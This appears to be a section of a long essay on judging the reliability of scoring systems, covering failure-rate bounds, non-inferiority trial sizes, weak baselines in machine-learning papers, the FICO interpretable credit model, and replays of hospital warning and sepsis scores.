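A person who can read a system does not have to test every part of it. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) give the example of a safety monitor whose input is a whole number, with small numbers far more common than large ones. The monitor returns "safe" for every input below 50, and its fault can occur only at 50 or above, which covers 0.57% of inputs. A logic solver can rule out faults in the other 99.43% in one step. The tester then samples only inputs of 50 or above, where each test is 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.

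NEWS2 is small enough to check completely. Its main table has 12,000 combinations of bands (5 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 6 × 2 × 5), and a computer can list the total for every one in under a second. Some claims can be checked without a computer, such as that every newly confused patient qualifies for an urgent review, however rare their other readings are, because new confusion scores 3. Sampling could not establish this as firmly. For eCARTv5, even two bands for each of its 97 inputs would give more than 10²⁹ combinations, which is too many to list.

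People who can read a system's rules can also tell which evidence still applies after a change. If a hospital alters one row of a scoring chart, staff can see which patients' totals could change and which could not. When a company retrains a learned model, any of its outputs may change, and most of the old test results may no longer apply.

This advantage shrinks as rule sets grow. Forty yes-or-no conditions have about a trillion combinations, and nobody can check them by eye unless the rules divide into parts that don't affect each other. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They thought proof might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problems in practice. So a large rule book shouldn't get credit for being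 readable unless somebody has recently read it and checked how its rules interact.

A proof also shows only that a program matches its specification. The Robodebt software could have been proved to average income correctly. Even when the specification is right, Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful design and proof are evidence that a program may have no faults, not that its failure rate is below a particular number. An assessor might reasonably be 95% sure that a ten-line rule has no faults and still have no idea how often it would fail if it had one.

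It is less clear what one would prove about a learned model. *SoK* (2026), a study of how laboratories certify security products, describes evaluators testing each claim on a list. A classifier's behaviour is a learned function with no such list. According to the study, it is an open question what the classifier's makers should claim and how to check those claims.

### When a clean record misleads

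The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a model gives 3,000 correct readings in a row, but they come from 30 patients. If it tends to fail on particular kinds of patient, the test is closer to 30 cases than 3,000, and the upper bound on its error rate is nearer 10% than 0.1%.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake or carry on. They calculated the lowest confidence in the monitor that the evidence could justify. If the assessor has any doubt that the cases are independent, a longer record without failures at first raises that confidence but eventually lowers it. A poor monitor can run for a very long time without failing if the car stays in easy conditions, and past a certain point this becomes the likelier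 explanation in the worst-case calculation. Evidence from harder conditions might remove the doubt, which more hours of the same driving can't do.

Their other main result is that the amount of testing needed after a failure can depend on how much detail the log records. After a single failure, an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed may conclude that a modest further run would restore confidence. If the log also records whether the monitor missed a danger or braked unnecessarily, the same cautious method can require about a thousand times as many cases, and under weaker starting assumptions no number of cases is enough.

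Distribution shift is a separate problem, because a bound applies only to the conditions tested. Testers can give more weight to under-represented groups, but *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* points out that weighting cannot replace observations from groups left out altogether. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) would limit any reliability certificate for an AI system to the mix of tasks and the model version tested.

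Testers also fix the failures they find, and then want to know how likely the next case is to fail in a new way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stopping rule for this. After each session, the tester records whether the system failed in a new way, and the method updates an upper bound on the chance of another new kind of failure. Unlike an ordinary confidence bound, this one stays valid however often the tester checks it.

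The researchers tried the rule on records of AI agents writing software. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%. With no failures, that many sessions would have given a bound of about 0.1%, but these agents often failed in new ways. Using an automated judge with human spot checks reduced the number of sessions people had to label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

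The method can allow for a difference between testing and use only if the tester knows what the difference is. It also counts trivial and disastrous failures equally. Li and colleagues note that no sampling method can put a limit on expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited damage.

### Better, or no worse

A ward choosing between two warning scores needs to compare their failure rates, not show that either is extremely reliable, since both will miss patients every week. A superiority test checks whether the new system is better than the incumbent, while a non-inferiority test checks whether any loss is smaller than the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss considered acceptable.

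Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points of sensitivity. The ward calculates a 95% confidence interval for the new system's sensitivity minus the old one's. If the whole interval is above −5, the new system is non-inferior, and if it is all above 0, it is superior. An interval from −4 to +2 passes the non-inferiority test. A smaller trial with the same estimate might give −9 to +7, which is too wide to show whether the new system is non-inferior. That result would probably be reported as "no significant difference", which a hospital could easily mistake for evidence that the two systems are equally good.

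Now suppose NEWS catches 80% of deteriorating patients at the chosen threshold and the new model is exactly as good. The hospital accepts a 2.5% risk of approving a model that is really 5 points worse, and wants a 90% chance (the trial's power) of approving this one. Those two choices correspond to 1.96 and 1.282 on the normal curve. The number of deteriorating patients needed in each arm of the trial is

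(1.96 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,345

If 2% of patients deteriorate, that means about 67,000 patients per arm.

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the margin from 5 points to 2.5 quadruples it. If the model is really 2 points worse than NEWS, which the 5-point margin allows, the trial needs about 3,870 deteriorating patients per arm for the model to have the same chance of passing. If the model is 2 points better and the hospital wants to prove superiority, the trial needs about 8,080 per arm.

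A paired design needs fewer patients because both systems score the same people. Patients whom both catch or both miss reveal no difference, so chance variation comes only from those on whom the systems disagree. If they disagree on 10% of deteriorating patients, the calculation becomes

(1.96 + 1.282)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 420

That is about 21,000 patients in total, instead of 134,000 across two arms. The hospital could collect them by shadow running, but because only one system guides care, the comparison shows whom each system would flag and not whether patients do better. It can also be biased against the incumbent, because a patient whose deterioration is averted after a NEWS alarm is not counted as a true case.

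Live trials often assign whole hospitals to one system or the other, and patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If each hospital contributes 100 deteriorating patients and the correlation between their outcomes is only 0.01, the trial needs roughly twice as many such patients as one that assigns patients individually.

A model could also pass by sounding the alarm for everyone, so the trial needs a limit on false alarms. A hospital that allows a loss of 5 points each time it replaces its system could go from 80% to 65% in three replacements without failing a test. The hospital can prevent this by comparing every new system with the original one.

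### Putting a price on lost oversight

Even a non-inferior model may be harder to oversee, and a hospital can try to set that loss against the model's benefits. The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose hidden faults arise 0.2 times a year, or once every five years, in either system. Each costs 50 units a month until somebody notices it, and staff take six months longer to notice one in the learned model. The extra cost is

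0.2 × 6 × 50 = 60 units a year

The new system must therefore save more than 60 units a year to be worth having. This figure includes only the loss from slower detection, not the value to patients or benefit claimants of being able to contest a decision.

A single average also hides rare, severe faults. If one fault in ten costs 5,000 units a month and the rest cost 50, the average is 545 and the break-even point rises to 654 units a year. A fault may also become more costly the longer it goes unnoticed, as happened with Robodebt, and the extra six months would then be the most expensive.

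The fault rate is hard to estimate. A hospital that has found no hidden faults in five years can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6 a year. At that rate, the break-even point in the original example rises from 60 units to 180. This bound assumes that staff would have found any hidden fault within the five years.

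## Research comparisons with well-tuned simple models

Even a very large test is misleading if the testers tune one system carefully and barely tune the other. Most published evidence for learned models comes from papers that compare a new model with a baseline on past records, and the people who built the new model usually set up the baseline too. Other researchers have repeatedly rebuilt such baselines more carefully and found that much of the reported advantage disappeared.

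### How a weak baseline looks like progress

Nearly every method has settings that someone must choose, such as how many trees to grow. Tuning means trying different settings and keeping whichever work best on records set aside for that purpose. Suppose a team builds a neural network to predict deterioration, and it is no better than the best simple method. The hypothetical figures below show how the team could still report a large gain without making up any data. Each row adds a flaw to those above it.

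| What the team does | Simple model's AUROC | Neural network's AUROC | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunes both equally and tests them on new patients | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Leaves out the best simple method and uses a weaker one | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Runs that weaker method once, on its default settings | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Tries 20 versions of the network and reports the best test score | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
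| Lets some patients appear in both the training and the test records | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Tests on ten data sets and reports the three most favourable | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

Reporting the best of 20 test scores tends to overstate performance. If each score has a chance error of about 0.01, the highest score among 20 equally good versions will be about 0.019 too high on average. The team could avoid this by using separate records to choose a version and using the test records only once.

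Leakage happens when information from the test records reaches the model during training. If a patient has readings in both the training and test sets, a flexible model can partly recognise her instead of predicting what will happen to her. A short rule is less able to do this. Leakage can also be harder to spot. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) dropped a test task after noticing that the number of times a row appeared in the test file revealed its answer.

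Developers can report selectively by choosing which rivals to compare against, as well as which results to publish. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point out that developers of language models usually pick the competitors, rerun them themselves and decide which benchmarks to report. They describe a re-examination of seven papers that credited reinforcement learning (training by reward) with improving models' reasoning. The papers reported much lower scores for the models before this training than earlier tests had, and the improvement disappeared when measured against the earlier scores.

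Most of these flaws can arise without dishonesty. A team knows its own method best and has little reason to keep improving a competing method once its own performs better.

In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) used a fairer design to compare programs that generate artificial records. Shrivastava fixed the hypothesis, the main measure and the analysis before the main runs, gave each method about 20 tuning trials, and repeated each final run with five random seeds (starting points for a program's random choices). All 2,220 results are public, including those that contradicted one of the predictions. In 81% of the comparisons, the gap between the two best methods was smaller than the variation between seeds, so running each method only once could have made either look better.

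### Where careful baselines caught up

Ellington and colleagues cite three well-known cases. In 2019 Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach were able to reproduce seven neural-network methods for recommending products, and simpler methods could often beat six of them. In 2022 Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared methods on 45 tables of data and found that trees still beat neural networks on medium-sized tables, even after extensive tuning. In 2023 Zeng and colleagues found that linear models with a single layer forecast time series better than the Transformers they tested, across nine data sets. (Transformers are the type of neural network behind chatbots.)

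The most detailed audit concerns fluid flow. Engineers have spent decades refining solvers, the programs that calculate how fluids move, and many papers report learned models that do the job faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked these papers against two rules. First, a paper must compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. Second, the solver must be efficient for the problem.

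Of the 76 papers that reported beating a standard solver, 60 broke at least one rule and only 14 clearly followed both. The papers that followed both tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers, with stronger solvers, which beat the learned model in seven. They found only four papers that reported a learned model doing worse than the solver, and they argue that researchers leave many such results unpublished.

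The first rule applies to warning scores too, because raising the NEWS alarm threshold from 5 to 7 reduces false alarms but misses more patients. If a learned model tuned to catch only as many cases as NEWS does at 7 were compared with NEWS at 5, the model would get credit for a reduction in false alarms that the hospital could have achieved by raising the NEWS threshold. A fair comparison would hold either sensitivity or the number of alarms equal.

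### Newer models for tables

The result that favoured trees is now out of date, because neural networks for tables have improved. Developers train a network called a tabular foundation model in advance on billions of rows, largely from artificial tables, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to train it from scratch on its own data. The hospital or bank supplies its past cases together with the new one, and the network uses them all at once to make a prediction.

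Researchers compare these models on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets with between 748 and 150,000 rows, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), written by the developers of one such model, reports that the model's strongest version beat two settings of AutoGluon, a program that combines many tuned models, in 79% and 82% of TabArena's tests. AutoGluon is hard to beat, so this is good evidence that the new models are more accurate on many tables. But a win rate doesn't show how much more accurate they are, because a lead of 0.001 counts the same as a lead of 0.05.

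Comparisons between these models are still sometimes uneven. A developer can improve a prediction by running a model several times on altered copies of the table and averaging the answers, and *FTFM* (2026) reports that results depend on how well each developer does this. It therefore ranks the models twice, once with a single run each and once with averaging. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) states that its comparison is uneven because its own models trained on less data, 6.4 billion rows compared with an estimated 40 to 100 billion or more for the leading models.

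A tabular foundation model is probably harder for the people overseeing it to follow than boosted trees. Its prediction depends on the network's weights and on every past case in the table, so correcting one old record could change the score of any new patient.

### Predicting what happens when genes change

In biology, a baseline that only adds and subtracts has beaten some of the largest models. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep learning models that predict how a cell responds when scientists alter its genes. Five were foundation models, trained beforehand on data from large numbers of cells.

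The main data came from an experiment that had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together, and measured the activity of 19,264 genes each time. The models learned from all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The baseline used only the single changes:

activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells

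On the researchers' logarithmic scale, if a gene has an activity of 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 with A and 5.5 with B, adding the two increases to 5.0 gives a prediction of 6.5 for A and B together. All seven models had substantially larger errors than predictions made this way.

The sum of two genes' separate effects can't predict cases where altering both has an unexpected effect, which is where a complex model ought to help. But the deep models were no better at finding those cases than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. Several gave almost the same prediction whichever genes the scientists had altered. For single genes that were not altered in the training data, no deep model consistently beat a baseline that always predicts the average of the training results.

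Earlier papers reported success partly because they compared their models with ones that were easy to beat. One paper used a linear model that seems to have predicted no change for any new gene. Another model used for comparison in those papers was not designed for new genes.

To avoid the opposite mistake, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked each model's developers to check how the researchers had run it. One group's correction made its model perform worse, so the researchers reported the original, better result.

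They used only four data sets, all from cancer cells. Working independently at the drug company Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found a simple baseline that beat the best deep models, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established methods across ten data sets. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer tests, which measure success differently, and describes the question as open. It recommends choosing the measure based on how scientists want to use the predictions.

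### Baselines built by an AI model

Building a good baseline takes time and knowledge of the task, so reviewers rarely do it. Ellington and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to build baselines for 36 tasks from papers that each presented a deep learning method. The papers were published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. The tasks included predicting how well a substance dissolves and how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

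For each task, the AI model wrote one program, which could run for up to 30 minutes on four ordinary processors. It had no internet access and could not use a model that somebody had already trained. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median result. They measured each baseline with a ratio that they call simple baseline strength:

strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) ÷ (published score − trivial score)

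The trivial score comes from a predictor that learns almost nothing, such as one that always predicts the average. A strength of 0 means a model does no better than that predictor, and a strength of 1 means it matches the published model.

One task was to estimate the force of a person's fingers from nerve signals. The trivial predictor had an error of 5.59, and the published model had an error of 1.95. The baseline's strength was 1.01, which corresponds to an error of about 1.91:

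(5.59 − 1.91) ÷ (5.59 − 1.95) = 3.68 ÷ 3.64 ≈ 1.01

Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the published model on 12 tasks. Its strength was below 50% on six tasks, all of which used raw data such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms. Deep learning is probably worth using on some problems of that kind, although the baseline came close to the published score on others with similar inputs.

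A baseline with a strength of 95.5% can still be meaningfully worse than the published model. If the published model has an AUROC of 0.95, the baseline has about 0.93 and puts 7 in every 100 pairs in the wrong order instead of 5. The ratio also doesn't show how good the published model was. On a task predicting how fast enzymes work, the published model explained only about a fifth of the variation, so a baseline could match it and still predict poorly.

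These baselines took little compute, but many were not legible. The researchers asked for a "reasonable" baseline, not a simple one, and relied on the time limit to keep the programs small. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The study therefore shows that a model needing much less compute can often replace a published one, but not that a point table could, so it is not evidence for keeping a chart like NEWS.

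A stricter version of the test would allow only models that a person can read. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026), in *Can AI be Easy?*, offer such a baseline for software engineering problems, such as choosing the settings that make a program run fastest. Their tool builds small decision trees from fewer than ten inputs, even when thousands are available. It gets 85–95% of the way to the best known result with fewer than 100 labelled examples. They say readers should not expect the finding to carry over to images, speech or the certification of safety-critical systems.

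Ellington and colleagues also gave the AI model more help than a reviewer starting from scratch would have. The documentation included the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, which indicated how good a result was possible without revealing the test answers. For the finger-force task, it also advised fitting a separate model for each person and direction of movement. In a version of the test without that advice, the strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15.

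The AI model may also have been trained on some of the papers. Memorization alone probably doesn't explain the results, because in a smaller test on nine tasks the median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and data but only 0.17 without the training data. The study used the published scores without rerunning the original models, and it could include only papers whose data were public.

A hospital or bank could now commission a strong baseline in an afternoon, at little cost, and ask for a readable one as well.

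### The FICO credit-scoring contest

A 2018 contest tested readable models. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released about 10,000 anonymised applications from homeowners who wanted to borrow against their homes. Contestants received 23 facts about each applicant's credit history and had to predict whether the person would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. FICO also wanted explanations of the predictions. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the organisers thought that no model could be both accurate and interpretable on these data.

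Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, built one anyway. Their program cuts each input into bands and learns a number of points for each band. One input is an outside estimate of the applicant's credit risk, on which a higher number means a safer borrower. An estimate of 63 or less adds 1.799 points, 64–70 adds 1.017, 71–75 adds 0.269, and anything higher subtracts points. The model sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, and turns each group's points into a risk between 0 and 1. It then combines the ten risks:

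final risk = σ(*b* + *a*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂ + … + *a*₁₀*r*₁₀)

Here each *r* is a group's risk, each *a* is its weight, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The researchers also constrained the risk to move in the sensible direction for inputs that have one, so a worse record of late payments can never improve an applicant's score.

The table gives AUROCs from Chen, Lin and colleagues' later paper on the same model, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). They tested the ordinary methods once on the raw inputs and once on inputs they had cut into bands.

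| Model | Raw inputs | Inputs in bands |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with ten groups | – | 0.806 |
| Additive model without groups | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network with two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Single decision tree | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

The additive model matched the best black boxes. The top five results differ by at most 0.006, while each model's score varied by about 0.025 from one test set to another. But comparing the additive model with a neural network on raw inputs would show a lead of 0.056, of which 0.050 comes from preparing the inputs. Supporters of readable models can undertune their rivals too. In this table the random forest did worse than a single tree, which is unusual and may mean its settings were poor.

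The model is also less transparent than it looks, because its outside risk estimate is a summary of other risk markers. A loan officer can see how many points an estimate of 63 adds, but not why the applicant has that estimate.

Chen and colleagues doubted that FICO would want to release a readable model, since a lender or scoring company may profit from keeping its method secret. But FICO agrees with them, on its blog, that highly predictive credit models do not have to be black boxes.

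### Why many models are almost equally good

The contest result has a possible general explanation, which also supports the claim behind Rudin's rule that readable models can often match black boxes. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that a data set rarely has one best model and usually has many that are about equally accurate. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within some small amount ε of the best:

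error of the model ≤ error of the best model + ε

On the FICO data, the additive model misclassified 26.2% of applicants. With ε set at 1 percentage point, the set includes logistic regression (26.9% error), XGBoost (26.8%) and the two-layer neural network (26.9%), all using inputs grouped into bands.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses this idea to argue that an accurate simple model often exists even when nobody has found one. A simple function can usually approximate a complicated one, as a staircase with a few steps can follow a smooth curve. The larger the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include one of these approximations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states more firmly that, under weak assumptions, a large enough set must contain a simple model.

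*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains that the set of models that perform about equally well tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends partly on illnesses and job losses that no credit file could have predicted. A complex model will fit chance patterns in the training records that do not help with new applicants. The modeller then has to restrict the model to simpler forms, and more of the remaining candidates perform about equally well. The paper cautions that the effect may be weaker on problems without much noise.

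A company could still fail to find the simple model, because the search for the best one can take too long to complete. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests first running several different kinds of algorithm. If they all do about equally well, as on the FICO data, searching for a simple model is probably worthwhile. There is less reason to expect a simple model to match the others in Jung and colleagues' tests, where random forests did better on average than short rules.

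"Simple" in these proofs can also mean mathematically simple, such as a polynomial of lower degree, which a loan officer might not be able to read. Somebody also has to choose ε, which works like a non-inferiority margin. For a bank with 100,000 applicants, 1 percentage point is 1,000 more wrong predictions. The set also depends on the best model available. If a tabular foundation model did much better than XGBoost on the FICO data, the additive model might no longer be in the set.

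Models with nearly equal accuracy can treat the same person differently. On the FICO data, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* reports that boosted trees relied most on the outside risk estimate, while logistic regression relied most on how much of their available credit people were using. An applicant with a good risk estimate and nearly full credit cards might get a loan from one model and not the other. Because the two models are about equally accurate, the bank can't justify that difference by accuracy and has to choose between them on other grounds. It can choose logistic regression, which is easier to read, and lose little accuracy.

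### From a benchmark to a lending desk

The FICO records cover only people whose accounts were opened, because repayment can't be observed for loans that were never made. FICO had also selected applicants who were already at risk, and about half of them defaulted. A model could do well on these records and still misjudge the people lenders had rejected, or the much safer applicants a bank sees every day. Splitting the records randomly into training and test sets adds to the problem because both sets come from the same period and the same lenders. For this reason, researchers have also tested models on later loans and on intensive care patients from other hospitals.

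Benchmarks also rarely include the system a model would replace. Chen and colleagues compared their model with other algorithms, not with a lender's existing rules and the staff who apply them and make exceptions. A bank can't tell from a benchmark win over XGBoost whether to replace its scorecard. Published results also leave out some of the work of changing systems. McGreivy and Hakim note that reported speed gains usually leave out the time it takes to produce the training data and train the model.

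The contest also did not measure how well people could oversee the models. FICO's experts examined the additive model and gave it an award, but they did not test whether loan officers catch more mistakes when they can read its points than when they use a black box.

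## Replays on past records: hospital warning scores and loans

In a replay, researchers run a new system and the one it would replace on stored cases, then compare both sets of scores with what happened next. Each system can use only what staff had recorded by the time of the score. The researchers must choose which outcome to count and set the alarms at comparable levels, and both choices can change which system looks better.

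### Six warning scores at seven Yale hospitals

Edelson and colleagues replayed 362,926 stays by adults on ordinary wards at seven Yale New Haven Health hospitals, from March 2019 to November 2023. They counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient died on the ward or went straight from there to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. This happened in 16,693 stays (4.6%).

The researchers compared three commercial products that they class as artificial intelligence with three point scores that a nurse can add up. The products were eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which Epic Systems supplies with its hospital records software. The point scores were NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The researchers set each tool's moderate alarm to catch about the same share of cases as a NEWS threshold of 5, and its high alarm to go off for about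 the same share of non-cases as a NEWS threshold of 7. To stop long stays from dominating the results, they drew one reading at random from each stay and repeated the draw 100 times.

| Score | AUROC | Correct alarms, moderate level | Correct alarms, high level | Cases caught, high level | Median warning, high level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 42.5% | 11 hours |
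| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 30.5% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 31.5% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 27.9% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 24.2% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 27.6% | 5 hours |

The warning times count a missed case as zero hours. At the moderate level, every score gave a median warning of at least 20 hours, and NEWS gave more warning than eCARTv5 (31 hours compared with 22).

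eCARTv5 clearly beat NEWS. Over whole stays, its moderate alarm went off for 41,540 fewer patients than the NEWS alarm and missed only 66 more deteriorations. Its high alarm went off for 4,809 fewer patients and caught 1,473 more deteriorations. Few wards would turn down that improvement if it held up in use.

Of the other two products, the Rothman Index tied with NEWS on AUROC and the Epic index did worse. Both had a lower share of correct alarms than NEWS at each level. A hospital that replaced NEWS with either would have given up a score its nurses could check, without gaining accuracy. One learned model's good result is therefore weak evidence that another will do well.

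Two of the researchers had a financial stake in the result. Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, and she and Churpek earn royalties from a patent on eCART. However, two of the four people who ran the statistics were Yale researchers who declared no interests, and the National Institutes of Health paid for the work. Yale New Haven Health (2024) also relied on the findings, installing eCART in all seven of its hospitals nine months before the paper came out. A replay by a team with no connection to the product would still be better evidence.

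The comparison was also slightly uneven. Hospital software had calculated the Epic and Rothman scores live, while the researchers calculated the other four afterwards from stored records, which tend to be cleaner. This probably made little difference. When Churpek and colleagues compared live and stored scores for eCARTv5, the AUROCs differed by 0.008, much less than eCARTv5's lead of 0.087 over the Epic index at Yale. Its lead over NEWS avoids this problem, since both scores were calculated from stored records.

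Other replays have ranked the scores differently. Edelson and colleagues cite studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University in which the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS. The Vanderbilt researchers counted a call to the hospital's rapid response team as deterioration. If staff called the team because they had seen a high Epic score, the study would count that call as a correct prediction. Both studies also counted every reading, which lowered every score's AUROC, so AUROCs from different papers aren't comparable even for the same model.

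It is less clear that eCARTv5 did better because it was complex. Two of its most influential inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, and none of the other five scores uses either. The study did not test a point table with those two inputs added, and such a table might have closed some of the gap.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic also sells a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) replayed the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. Of every 1,000 stays, about 70 involved sepsis. The alarm went off in nearly 200 of the 1,000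 and caught about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the discrepancy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and dropped scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not think Epic had analysed its data wrongly.

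Later results were mixed. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external validation scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

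This first version was a logistic regression, one of the easier kinds of model to interpret, so its failure is weak evidence against complex models. It more likely failed because of the outcome it learned to predict and its use of antibiotics as an input.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from boosted trees, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 stays at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with 7–14% of the old version's. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site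 and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few.

Staff at these hospitals responded to the new model's alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those same orders to decide who had sepsis. An alert could therefore count as correct partly because it had prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues point out that the rate of sepsis stayed the same after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. They didn't compare either version with NEWS.

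Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) by hiding the new model's scores from staff. Across 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts, the model's AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's, 0.89 under the one researchers mostly use, and 0.85 under one designed for public health statistics. Under the second definition, it fell to 0.75 when the team counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, since such an order often means a doctor already suspects sepsis. The choice of patients made a similar difference. Two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and most of those patients were easy to recognise as non-cases. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was also 0.75.

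### Training on early years and testing on later ones

A replay can also check whether a model stays accurate over time. Lukas (2026) argues in *Epistemic Compression* that when conditions keep changing, as in medicine and finance, complex models learn details of the past that soon stop being true. Simple models are safer, on this view, because they lack the capacity to learn those details. To test this, Lukas trained several models on early records and scored them on later ones without refitting.

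The first data set came from LendingClub, a US online lender. Lukas trained on 75,088 loans from 2011–2012 and tested on 357,907 loans from 2013–2014 and 668,651 from 2015–2016. The paper gives the total as 1.35 million, but the three periods add up to about 1.10 million. A Transformer designed for tables had an AUROC of 0.720 on its training loans and 0.681 on the last period. The AUROC of a logistic regression with eight inputs never fell below 0.674 and rose by 0.020 between the first period and the last, so it must have ended at 0.694 or higher.

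The simple regression beat the Transformer, but it may not have beaten boosted trees. The trees lost 0.020 from a training score that Lukas calls similar to the Transformer's, which would leave them at about 0.70, roughly level with the regression. One of the regression's eight inputs was the interest rate, which normally reflects the lender's own estimate of risk, so some of the regression's accuracy may have come from LendingClub's scoring.

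The second data set covered 68,546 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. Lukas compared two models for predicting death in hospital, a logistic regression using nine inputs and a neural network using every available numerical input.

| Model | 2008–2014 (training) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

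Lukas picks the regression as the better model because its AUROC barely changed between the first period and the last, while the neural network's fell by 0.194. But the neural network was more accurate in both later periods, and a hospital choosing between them in 2015 would have ranked its patients better with the network. Stability is a poor basis for choosing a model, because one that gave every patient the same score would be perfectly stable, with an AUROC of 0.5 in every period.

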